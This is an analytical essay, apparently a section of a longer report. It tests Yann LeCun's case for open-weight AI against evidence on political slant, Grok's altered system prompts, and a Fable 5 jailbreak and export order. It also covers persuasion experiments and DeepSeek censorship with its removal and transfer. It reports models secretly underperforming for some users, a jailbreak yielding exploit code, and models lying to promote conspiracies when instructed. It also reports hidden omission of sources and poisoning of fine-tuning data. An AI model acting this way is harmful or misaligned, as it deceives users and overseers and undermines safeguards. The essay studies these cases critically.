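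Where the developer was based also mattered. Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people whom the American models treated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those whom the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the Arab countries differed most from the rest. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was an extreme case on the progressive side when prompted in French or Spanish. American models answering in the same language also differed significantly from one another over progressive values.

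One weakness of the method is that each model rated its own text. A model that writes flattering text about a leader may also rate that text as neutral, in which case the scores would understate the slant. The models date from 2024, and a link between where a developer is based and its model's slant does not show whether anyone chose that slant.

Buyl and colleagues also decline to say which models are more neutral. They take the idea that neutrality may be impossible from philosophers such as Chantal Mouffe, who wants rival political views to compete openly, and their data cannot prove it. LeCun's statement that no unbiased system exists therefore goes further than the study. However, his argument only requires that developers in different places produce models with different sympathies. If they do, a country that relies on foreign models takes on some of those sympathies.

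### Guardrails and instructions on matters of fact

Later training gives a developer more deliberate control, since it can teach a model to refuse some requests whatever the operator's instructions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and told it that it could lie. Several leading models with their standard guardrails complied, and on average they raised belief about as readily as they lowered it. People who talked to a model promoting the theory found it more informative than others found the debunking model, and came away with more trust in AI.

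OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the conspiracy theories. So whether an operator's request produced propaganda or a refusal depended on what the developer had done beforehand. The operator's instructions also mattered. When the researchers told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much less effective at promoting the theories. A later correction undid the increase in belief.

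These results limit LeCun's claim that bias is in the eye of the beholder. People can disagree endlessly about whether a description of Edward Snowden is fair, but a conspiracy theory can usually be shown to be false with evidence that both sides could check. The second premise holds much better for values and emphasis than for facts. A developer or a regulator can therefore reduce some bias by pushing a model towards accuracy, without settling any question of values or relying on a variety of assistants.

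### Grok's instructions and the sources it used

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the best-known cases of a changed system prompt. Its assistant Grok answers users on the social network X, which Musk also owns. In three incidents in 2025 a change to Grok's instructions altered its political answers, and each time xAI or one of its leaders explained publicly what had happened.

In February users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company had reversed it. The instruction removed these sources from the material Grok had fetched before it wrote its answer, without changing the model's weights. A user who saw only the reply would have had no reason to suspect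 that anything was missing.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. According to xAI, someone had bypassed its review process early that morning and changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

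In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the code that fed instructions to the assistant. Grok's instructions then included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct and reflecting the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The posts in a thread were part of Grok's input, so here too fetched material contributed to the harm.

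These explanations come from the company at fault, and outsiders could not check who made the changes or why. But they show that one employee could alter a widely used assistant's political answers within hours, without retraining it. People noticed because the results were crude. An instruction to mention one side's best argument second would have been far harder to spot.

The Grok incidents fit LeCun's worry about concentrated control, but open weights, his remedy, would not have prevented them. Even if anyone could have downloaded Grok's weights, users of X would have read the same replies, because X's operator would still have written the system prompt. Open weights would have helped only those who switched to another operator's version. Publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised to do, addresses the operator's control of the prompt more directly.

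Commercial interests can also steer an assistant through the material it presents. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people pick an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or an assistant built on one of five leading models. Without telling the participants, the researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Persuasion by the assistant nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. This result applies better to subjects on which users start without an opinion, and is a poor guide to how easily an assistant could change someone's vote, because few people have firm convictions about which e-book to take.

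### A model that quietly did less

A developer can also restrict access for certain kinds of request without changing the rest of the service. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the accompanying technical document that the system would recognise requests aimed at developing leading language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher using Fable 5 to build a rival AI would get help from a weaker model instead.

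AI researchers protested, and within days Anthropic apologised and changed the policy so that flagged requests would openly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The policy affected a narrow group and had nothing to do with politics, but a developer can use the same mechanism to send requests on any subject that software can recognise to a weaker model. Customers who see only the replies can't easily distinguish a deliberate downgrade from an ordinary poor answer, and they knew about this one because Anthropic had documented it.

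### The export order of June 2026

The clearest case of withdrawn access involved the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use one underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive work.

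Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to officials, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that the caller did not describe (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to place both models under export controls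 covering every location outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside the country. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Older Claude models stayed available.

In his letter, Lutnick gave the official reason as a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would employ the models. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after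 he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. Other government departments had not reviewed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a congressional committee that no such review had been needed (S&P Global, 2026).

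*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) notes that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. It adds that some in the industry saw the June order as partly further punishment, not just a security measure. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

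The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that all eight other models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

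Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's analysis, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a specific leading model on security grounds. It warns companies that such an order covers not only chat but also sales platforms and programming tools that send requests to the model in the background, so a business may depend on a controlled model without knowing it.

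LeCun accepted part of the government's reasoning. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie. He called it a fundamental flaw that American models are closed, and contrasted them with the many Chinese models that have open weights, but he expected the ban itself to have no great effect. Officials said they feared a tool that finds security holes, so the charge of suppressing knowledge does not fully answer their argument. The easier it was for foreigners to switch to another model, the less the order harmed their access to information.

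For the fourth premise, the episode is strong evidence that a single government department can withdraw a leading model, but hardly any evidence that it can control what people learn from assistants. The department removed the model from users everywhere within hours of its written order and kept it from the public for more than two weeks. Nobody claimed that the purpose was to change what people read, and users could still ask an older Claude model, or a competitor's, about the news.

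### Why nobody could have recalled downloaded weights

Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic owns or rents. Each question goes to those computers and the model's reply comes back, so Anthropic only had to stop answering questions to withdraw the model.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the weights are files on their own disk. A program can load them and run the model on the user's computer without the developer's permission or an internet connection. A government can order the developer to take down the files and stop issuing updates, and it can forbid people under its jurisdiction to use or share their copies. But it cannot remotely turn off a copy on a hospital's server in Dakar. Kahn reports that the security researcher Peter Girnus, commenting on the June order, recalled that earlier attempts to restrict exports of software, such as strong encryption in the 1990s,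 had generally failed.

This protection has limits that matter for LeCun's proposal. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use open ones through a hosting company, and an order can reach a host as easily as it reached Anthropic. A downloaded copy also stays the same while the proprietary models improve. Most importantly, a ministry that had relied on Fable 5 in June would have needed an open model of similar quality ready to take over and its own software already adapted to that model, which the existence of open weights does not by itself provide.

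The same property has a drawback. Anthropic could close the hole for all its users at once after Amazon found it, but no developer can do this for copies it doesn't control.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hidden argument

Control over answers endangers democracy only if altered answers alter minds. Two large experiments from 2026 seem at first to disagree about this.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or AI system trying to change their rating, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with ChatGPT about a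 neutral subject. Relative to this group, ordinary people moved participants by 4.7 points and winners of an online persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 after about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

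In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional fundraisers.

When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

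All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which the other side argued at length. A company that wanted to sway its users secretly would have to work differently. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested secret persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

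Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

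The two experiments are consistent once we account for exposure. The average effect of a hidden campaign is the share of people it reaches multiplied by the effect on those it reaches. If the hidden arguments worked as well as the open conversation on everyone who met them, an average of 0.034 would mean that they reached only 0.034 / 0.36, or about 9%, of the group. At the other extreme, the arguments reached everyone and persuaded almost nobody. The first possibility is more worrying because a company could increase exposure by steering conversations towards its subject, although this would also make the campaign easier to notice.

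Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that although every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, we lack evidence that it is changing minds on a large scale outside experiments.

### What the experiments imply for the fourth premise

It now looks unlikely that the owner of a popular assistant could quietly reverse a population's opinions in a few months, but a smaller effect could still matter. If a one-point shift held across a whole electorate, it would turn 49.5% support into 50.5%. The hidden chatbot in the experiment pushed each person away from their own view, so opinions moved in both directions, but an owner promoting a cause would push everyone the same way. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues point to the companies that build persuasive AI. Even if every campaign had equal access to it, these companies could favour one side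 by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Eight weeks is also short compared with the years for which people may use an assistant. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a slanted assistant adds the same small push e every week, and a fraction r of any earlier effect survives from one week to the next. The total effect then grows towards a ceiling:

e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r)

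If the effect fades as slowly as in the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 96% remains after each week, and eight weeks produce only some 30% of the final total. The one-point shift that Velez and colleagues measured would then level off at a little over three points. If the effect fades as quickly as in the earlier one-month follow-up, about 81% remains after each week, and the shift would grow only to about 1.2 points. The calculation assumes that people neither tire of the slant nor become more receptive to it, and that they hear nothing new from the other side. On these assumptions, a slant lasting years moves opinion by a few points at most, though no one can confirm that from an eight-week trial.

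Omission is a more serious gap. The hidden chatbot added arguments to its answers, whereas the February version of Grok left sources out. People can resist an argument they disagree with, but a missing fact gives them nothing to resist. In the experiment reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. When it had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points on average, with no detectable difference from open persuasion. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the effect was clearly weaker. If facts account for most of the persuasion, whoever selects them has much of the influence, even if the assistant never argues. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), one of the researchers behind two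 large studies of AI and voters warned that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

The experiments also don't test much of what LeCun fears. Velez and colleagues measured participants' existing views on an economic policy. LeCun is at least as concerned about languages and cultures. For example, a child in Senegal might learn her country's history from an assistant whose training text contains little of it. Researchers couldn't measure a shift in her opinion because she would have no earlier opinion to compare.

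## Testing whether open models lead to a variety of assistants

LeCun's fifth premise is that people need many different assistants. His sixth is that most countries can't train a competitive foundation model and therefore need an open one to adapt. An open-weight model lets anyone with the hardware build an assistant, but those assistants would not provide the variety he wants if they all had the same outlook. It therefore matters how much fine-tuning can change a model's outlook, and whether people choose the changed version.

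### What Perplexity changed in DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1, which its Chinese developer released in January 2025, is the best-studied case of an open-weight model with a political slant. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. Another Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. The difference between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology can't fully explain it.

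R1's censorship is in its weights, so downloading the model does not remove it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 rarely refused outright. In 97% of cases it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Yet it translated and summarised articles on the same subjects with no sign of censorship.

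Operators can add a filter on top of the weights. Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it themselves, but the official web version was much stricter. Anyone who runs QwQ-32B on their own computers avoids the website's filter immediately, whereas R1 needs further training.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, did that training in February 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the procedure. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the company built a program to recognise text about them. It used the program to find 40,000 prompts, prepared a factual answer to each in R1's style of reasoning, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. Perplexity published the new weights as R1 1776. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on four general tests of language and mathematics. The largest drop was about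 one percentage point, in competition mathematics.

| Who tested | Prompts | Original R1 | R1 1776 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 1,000 on censored subjects, in several languages | About 85% censored | 0% censored |
| Naseh and colleagues | 10,030 in English, all chosen because R1 censored them | 100% censored | 0% censored |
| China Media Project | Questions in Chinese on subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang | Chinese state position | Largely unchanged |

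The last row comes from China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media. It found that R1 1776 handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but still answered in Chinese that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times". This conflicts with *R1 1776*, Perplexity's description of the model, which reports a multilingual evaluation. Perplexity's judges may have accepted fluent answers that repeated the government's position, or the free service that China Media Project used may have run a different version. The difference between languages matters for LeCun's argument because he wants assistants to serve people in their own languages, and an adaptation that works in English may not work in others.

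The retraining may also have introduced errors. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer 600 of the censored prompts, then used two other AI models to judge whether its answers or R1 1776's were more accurate. One rated the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. These figures only compare the two answers, so they do not show how often either version was wrong. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

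Perplexity's work shows that outsiders can remove most of a model's censorship, at least in English, for far less than the cost of a new model, but it doesn't show that they usually will. China Media Project found that Nvidia, the American chip company, was offering R1 to businesses for $4,500 a year per chip, with no sign that it had been retrained. According to Nvidia's product information, developers who used the model were partly responsible for correcting bias.

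### Chinese positions in Japanese models

A company that adapts a model for another purpose may leave its political slant in place. Alibaba's Qwen models are popular with Japanese companies because they handle Japanese well and their licence allows commercial use. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, counted 19 Japanese models based on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. They tested four of the Qwen adaptations, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models, on 300 politically sensitive questions from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for testing models. They searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal or reservation.

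Such phrases appeared in 40.7% of the Chinese models' answers and 5.8% of Llama's. The rates for the four Japanese models were 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%. Their three developers had trained all four further on Japanese text, so training in the local language does not by itself explain why the phrases disappeared from two models' answers but remained in some of the others'. One of the four answered a question about Taiwan by citing the Chinese constitution and calling the island an inseparable part of China. Some of the 19 models nevertheless count as "domestic base models" in Japanese government projects.

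Counting phrases is a rough method. One Llama model scored 21.3%, probably because of ordinary caution, and one Chinese model scored zero. Ito and Takaguchi also withheld the names of the four adaptations, so readers can't compare each with the Qwen version it came from. Still, the spread from 0% to 35.7% suggests the result depends on what the adapter does. LeCun's Project Tapestry would add cultural material earlier, while the base model is being trained.

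Slant can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an experiment in which CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT tested it with 152 pairs of prompts, each containing a question about China and a similar one about something else. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model answered that there was.

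According to CTGT's post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the company started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used DeepSeek only to teach it finance. The experiment therefore showed that an American model did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship, but it did not involve removing censorship from a Chinese model.

The censorship does transfer when the training examples cover the sensitive subject. Naseh and colleagues added 30 prompts about Taiwan, with R1's censored answers, to 1,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and to some questions on other Chinese subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell.

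It is just as easy to slant a model deliberately. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature* fine-tuned Llama 2 on 6,400 news examples scripted by the Chinese state. The altered model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as a democracy. A government that adapts an open model for its citizens could use the same method to promote itself.

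American open models have political limits as well. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick complied every time the target was Donald Trump or King Charles, but refused all five times for each of Xi Jinping, Thailand's king and Cambodia's king. A Thai group that wanted an assistant that could criticise its own monarchy would have to train the model not to refuse.

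Open weights make censorship easier to trace. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 is neither a superficial layer over a neutral model nor a permanent part of it. Researchers who have the weights can run R1 without DeepSeek's filters and see what censorship remains. With a proprietary model, they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from an external filter.

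### Similar answers from different companies

If most models give much the same answers, switching between them adds little variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 real requests that allow many good answers, such as one for a metaphor about time. They tested more than 70 models, open and proprietary, and reported 25 in detail.

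To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and GPT-4o, an American proprietary one, scored 0.81. When asked to advertise phone cases, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models.

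Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the comparison with unrelated requests makes the models look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format even if their ideas differ. The pairs they selected, which answered the same request with different ideas, had a median similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Same-request pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after the correction. Neither group collected answers from people, so their results can't show whether models are more alike than human writers.

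The metaphors are easier to interpret than the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In the original study, 90.2% of the answers from 43 open-weight models did the same, which shows that this many open-weight models can still produce very little variety. The two figures are not a fair comparison of open and proprietary models, because the models date from different periods and the wording of the request differed slightly.

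Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of the answers. An operator can do this with a system prompt, without access to the weights. For stories, slogans and metaphors, customers of a proprietary service may therefore be able to get some of the variety that LeCun expects from open models.

These experiments provide little evidence about politics. Buyl and colleagues found clear differences between Chinese and American models when they described political figures. Two models may write nearly the same advertisement and still describe a Hong Kong opposition leader differently. But LeCun worries about culture as well as political opinion, and a child's request for a story is closer to the requests in *Artificial Hivemind* than to those Buyl and colleagues used.

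### When every assistant shares the same mistakes

Reliance on a single model has a drawback even if that model is the most accurate one available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, in the case of firms ranking job applicants. Each firm may choose better with the shared algorithm than with its own judgement, yet the firms together can end up with worse employees. Firms that share a ranking overlook the same good applicants, some of whom a firm ranking separately could have found.

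The same effect can arise with assistants. Suppose three separately built assistants each answer a factual question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A new model is right 85% of the time, so each operator has a reason to adopt it. The table compares the original three assistants with two alternatives. In the first, all three operators adopt the new model unchanged. In the second, they fine-tune it until their assistants' mistakes are independent on half of all questions.

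| Assistants | One assistant is right | The majority is right | All three are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separately built | 80% | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| Identical copies of the new model | 85% | 85% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned from the new model | 85% | 89.5% | 7.7% |

For the separately built assistants, the majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). All three are wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). The new model helps someone who asks one assistant, but comparing three identical copies of it provides no extra information.

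In this example, fine-tuning restores nearly all the accuracy of a majority vote, which supports LeCun's plan. But errors shared by all three assistants are still almost ten times as common as with separate models, and people are least likely to notice these errors. A teacher and a journalist who checked such a fact with different assistants would get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation. It is unknown how independent real fine-tuned assistants are, though the Japanese results suggest that their independence varies a great deal.

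The harm from monoculture depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the loss is in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Both works measure the quality of hires, which is at most loosely comparable to what happens in a society where everyone receives the same account of an election.

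### How far behind open models are and who makes them

LeCun expects people to use the best system available, so variety also depends on the quality of open models. Since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the most capable closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. The difference in score is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts the lag at nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3 at the end of 2024 and at two to three and a half months for the best recent releases. The gap also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence tasks.

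The gap between open and closed models is now small enough for many paying customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one did economically valuable work with R1, but that the newer open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its money. In late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. They now handle most of it, and the seven most used models there are all open-weight, according to NeuronFeed.

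The public has not switched to open models, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude still receive nearly all web visits to the seven largest assistants. Open models' lag of a few months is unlikely to fully explain this, since many everyday questions do not need the newest model.

The open models that developers choose come mostly from the same two countries as the proprietary assistants. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), total downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones by August 2025, and the lead had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* reports that in the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American models for 36.5%, leaving 22.5% for everyone else. These figures fit LeCun's claim that most countries can't train a competitive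 model, but they don't show whether other countries lacked the means or made different choices.

Downloads are also concentrated in very few models. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of the site's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and that developers who adapt a model start from Qwen more often than from any other. It also finds that models with under 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date. One small Qwen model accounted for 105 million of the 444 million Qwen downloads that Ito and Takaguchi counted in August 2025. Leading assistants use far larger models, so download counts are a poor guide to where people get their information.

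Adapted and national models have much smaller audiences. The 19 Japanese models had 133,504 downloads in total, 0.03% of Qwen's. Switzerland's Apertus avoids inherited slant more thoroughly, because its makers chose all the training data and published it. But none of the seven largest assistants, a group that takes about 50 million web visits a month to join, is based on Apertus or another national model. That is a high threshold for a country of nine million people, and hospitals or ministries may use such a model internally without appearing in any public count. Even so, open models have so far led to many adaptations but few widely used alternatives.

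### Computing power, defaults and the case of web search

One explanation for the small audiences is that control over assistants depends largely on resources other than the model weights. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West accept that open models allow some outside scrutiny and let people reuse and extend them. But they argue that openness alone does not disperse power, because anyone who adapts a model still needs computing power to run it and a way to reach users. A few large companies own most of both. These companies also benefit from other people's work on open models, which they can build into their own products.

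Several parts of this argument hold up well. Chinese companies lead in open models, but Nvidia dominates the hardware that runs them, according to daily.dev. A country that downloads Qwen to avoid depending on American AI will therefore probably still buy American chips. Companies also build commercial products on other firms' open weights. Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Google's AI Overviews also reach people who never chose an assistant.

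The cost of running a finished open model has fallen by a factor of 6 to 50 over three years, according to Mozilla data in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. This cost is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, and Widder, Whittaker and West's point about computing power is stronger for training new models than for running existing ones.

Web search is a good test of LeCun's comparison with the internet. He is right that cheap hardware and open-source software replaced the proprietary machines behind early websites. Google runs its computers on Linux, an open-source operating system that any rival could also use, yet it still handles about 90% of searches. Open software lowered the cost of entry, but it did not give newcomers Google's index of the web, its record of what people search for and click on, or its place as the default in browsers and phones. In August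 2024 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying for that default position.

Browsers show the limits of open code even more clearly. Google publishes the code of Chromium, the basis of its Chrome browser. Microsoft used the same code to build Edge, the default browser on Windows computers, and made its own search engine, Bing, the default in Edge. Despite Microsoft's wealth and these defaults, Google's share of search barely moved.

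The comparison with search is less damaging to LeCun's argument in one respect. Open-source search software comes without an index, so a newcomer must still collect the web pages. A foundation model's weights already contain much of what its developer extracted from the training data, so publishing them is more like giving away the index. Someone who downloads a good open-weight model can offer a useful assistant within days, whereas nobody could build a useful search engine that quickly from open-source software such as Linux. The newcomer would still have to persuade people to switch from the assistant that came with their phone.

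### What the option to leave is worth

The best reply to Widder, Whittaker and West is that an open alternative can restrain a supplier even if few customers use it. Suppose a ministry pays *p* a year for a proprietary assistant. An open-weight model would cost *r* a year to run, switching would cost *s* once, and the ministry plans *T* years ahead. The proprietary model's better quality is worth *q* a year to the ministry. Staying makes sense only as long as

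p ≤ r + s/T + q

Suppose the open model would cost the ministry €7 million a year to run. Switching to it would cost a further €4 million, or €1 million a year over the ministry's four-year planning period, and the extra quality of the current supplier's service is worth €1 million a year. The supplier can then charge up to €9 million a year without losing the ministry. If there were no open model, the ministry's best alternative might be a rival proprietary service of equal quality at €12 million a year. With switching costs, the supplier's limit would be €13 million. The open model therefore saves the ministry up to €4 million a year, even if it never switches.

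The same reasoning applies to refusals, unwelcome terms and political slant, since each makes staying less attractive. OpenRouter's figures show that customers do leave when *s* is small, as it is for developers there, who can change models with little effort. For the wider public, defaults and habit keep *s* high. Most people cannot run a large model themselves, so they benefit only if an employer, school or competing company leaves on their behalf.

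The threat to leave also works best against faults that customers can detect, and slant is harder to detect than price. The ministry knows what it pays, but it must run tests like Pan and Xu's to find out whether its assistant leaves things out. An operator can introduce an omission overnight, as the Grok case in February 2025 shows.

It also requires a steady supply of new open models. Meta has moved away from releasing its models openly, and the Chinese companies that now publish most of the largest open-weight models could do the same. The ministry's downloaded copy would then fall further behind, so *q* would grow and the supplier could charge more each year.

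## Training a shared open model across countries

LeCun wants countries to train an open model together so that they have a secure supply of new ones. His sixth premise supports this plan only if institutions that can't build a competitive model alone can build one together.

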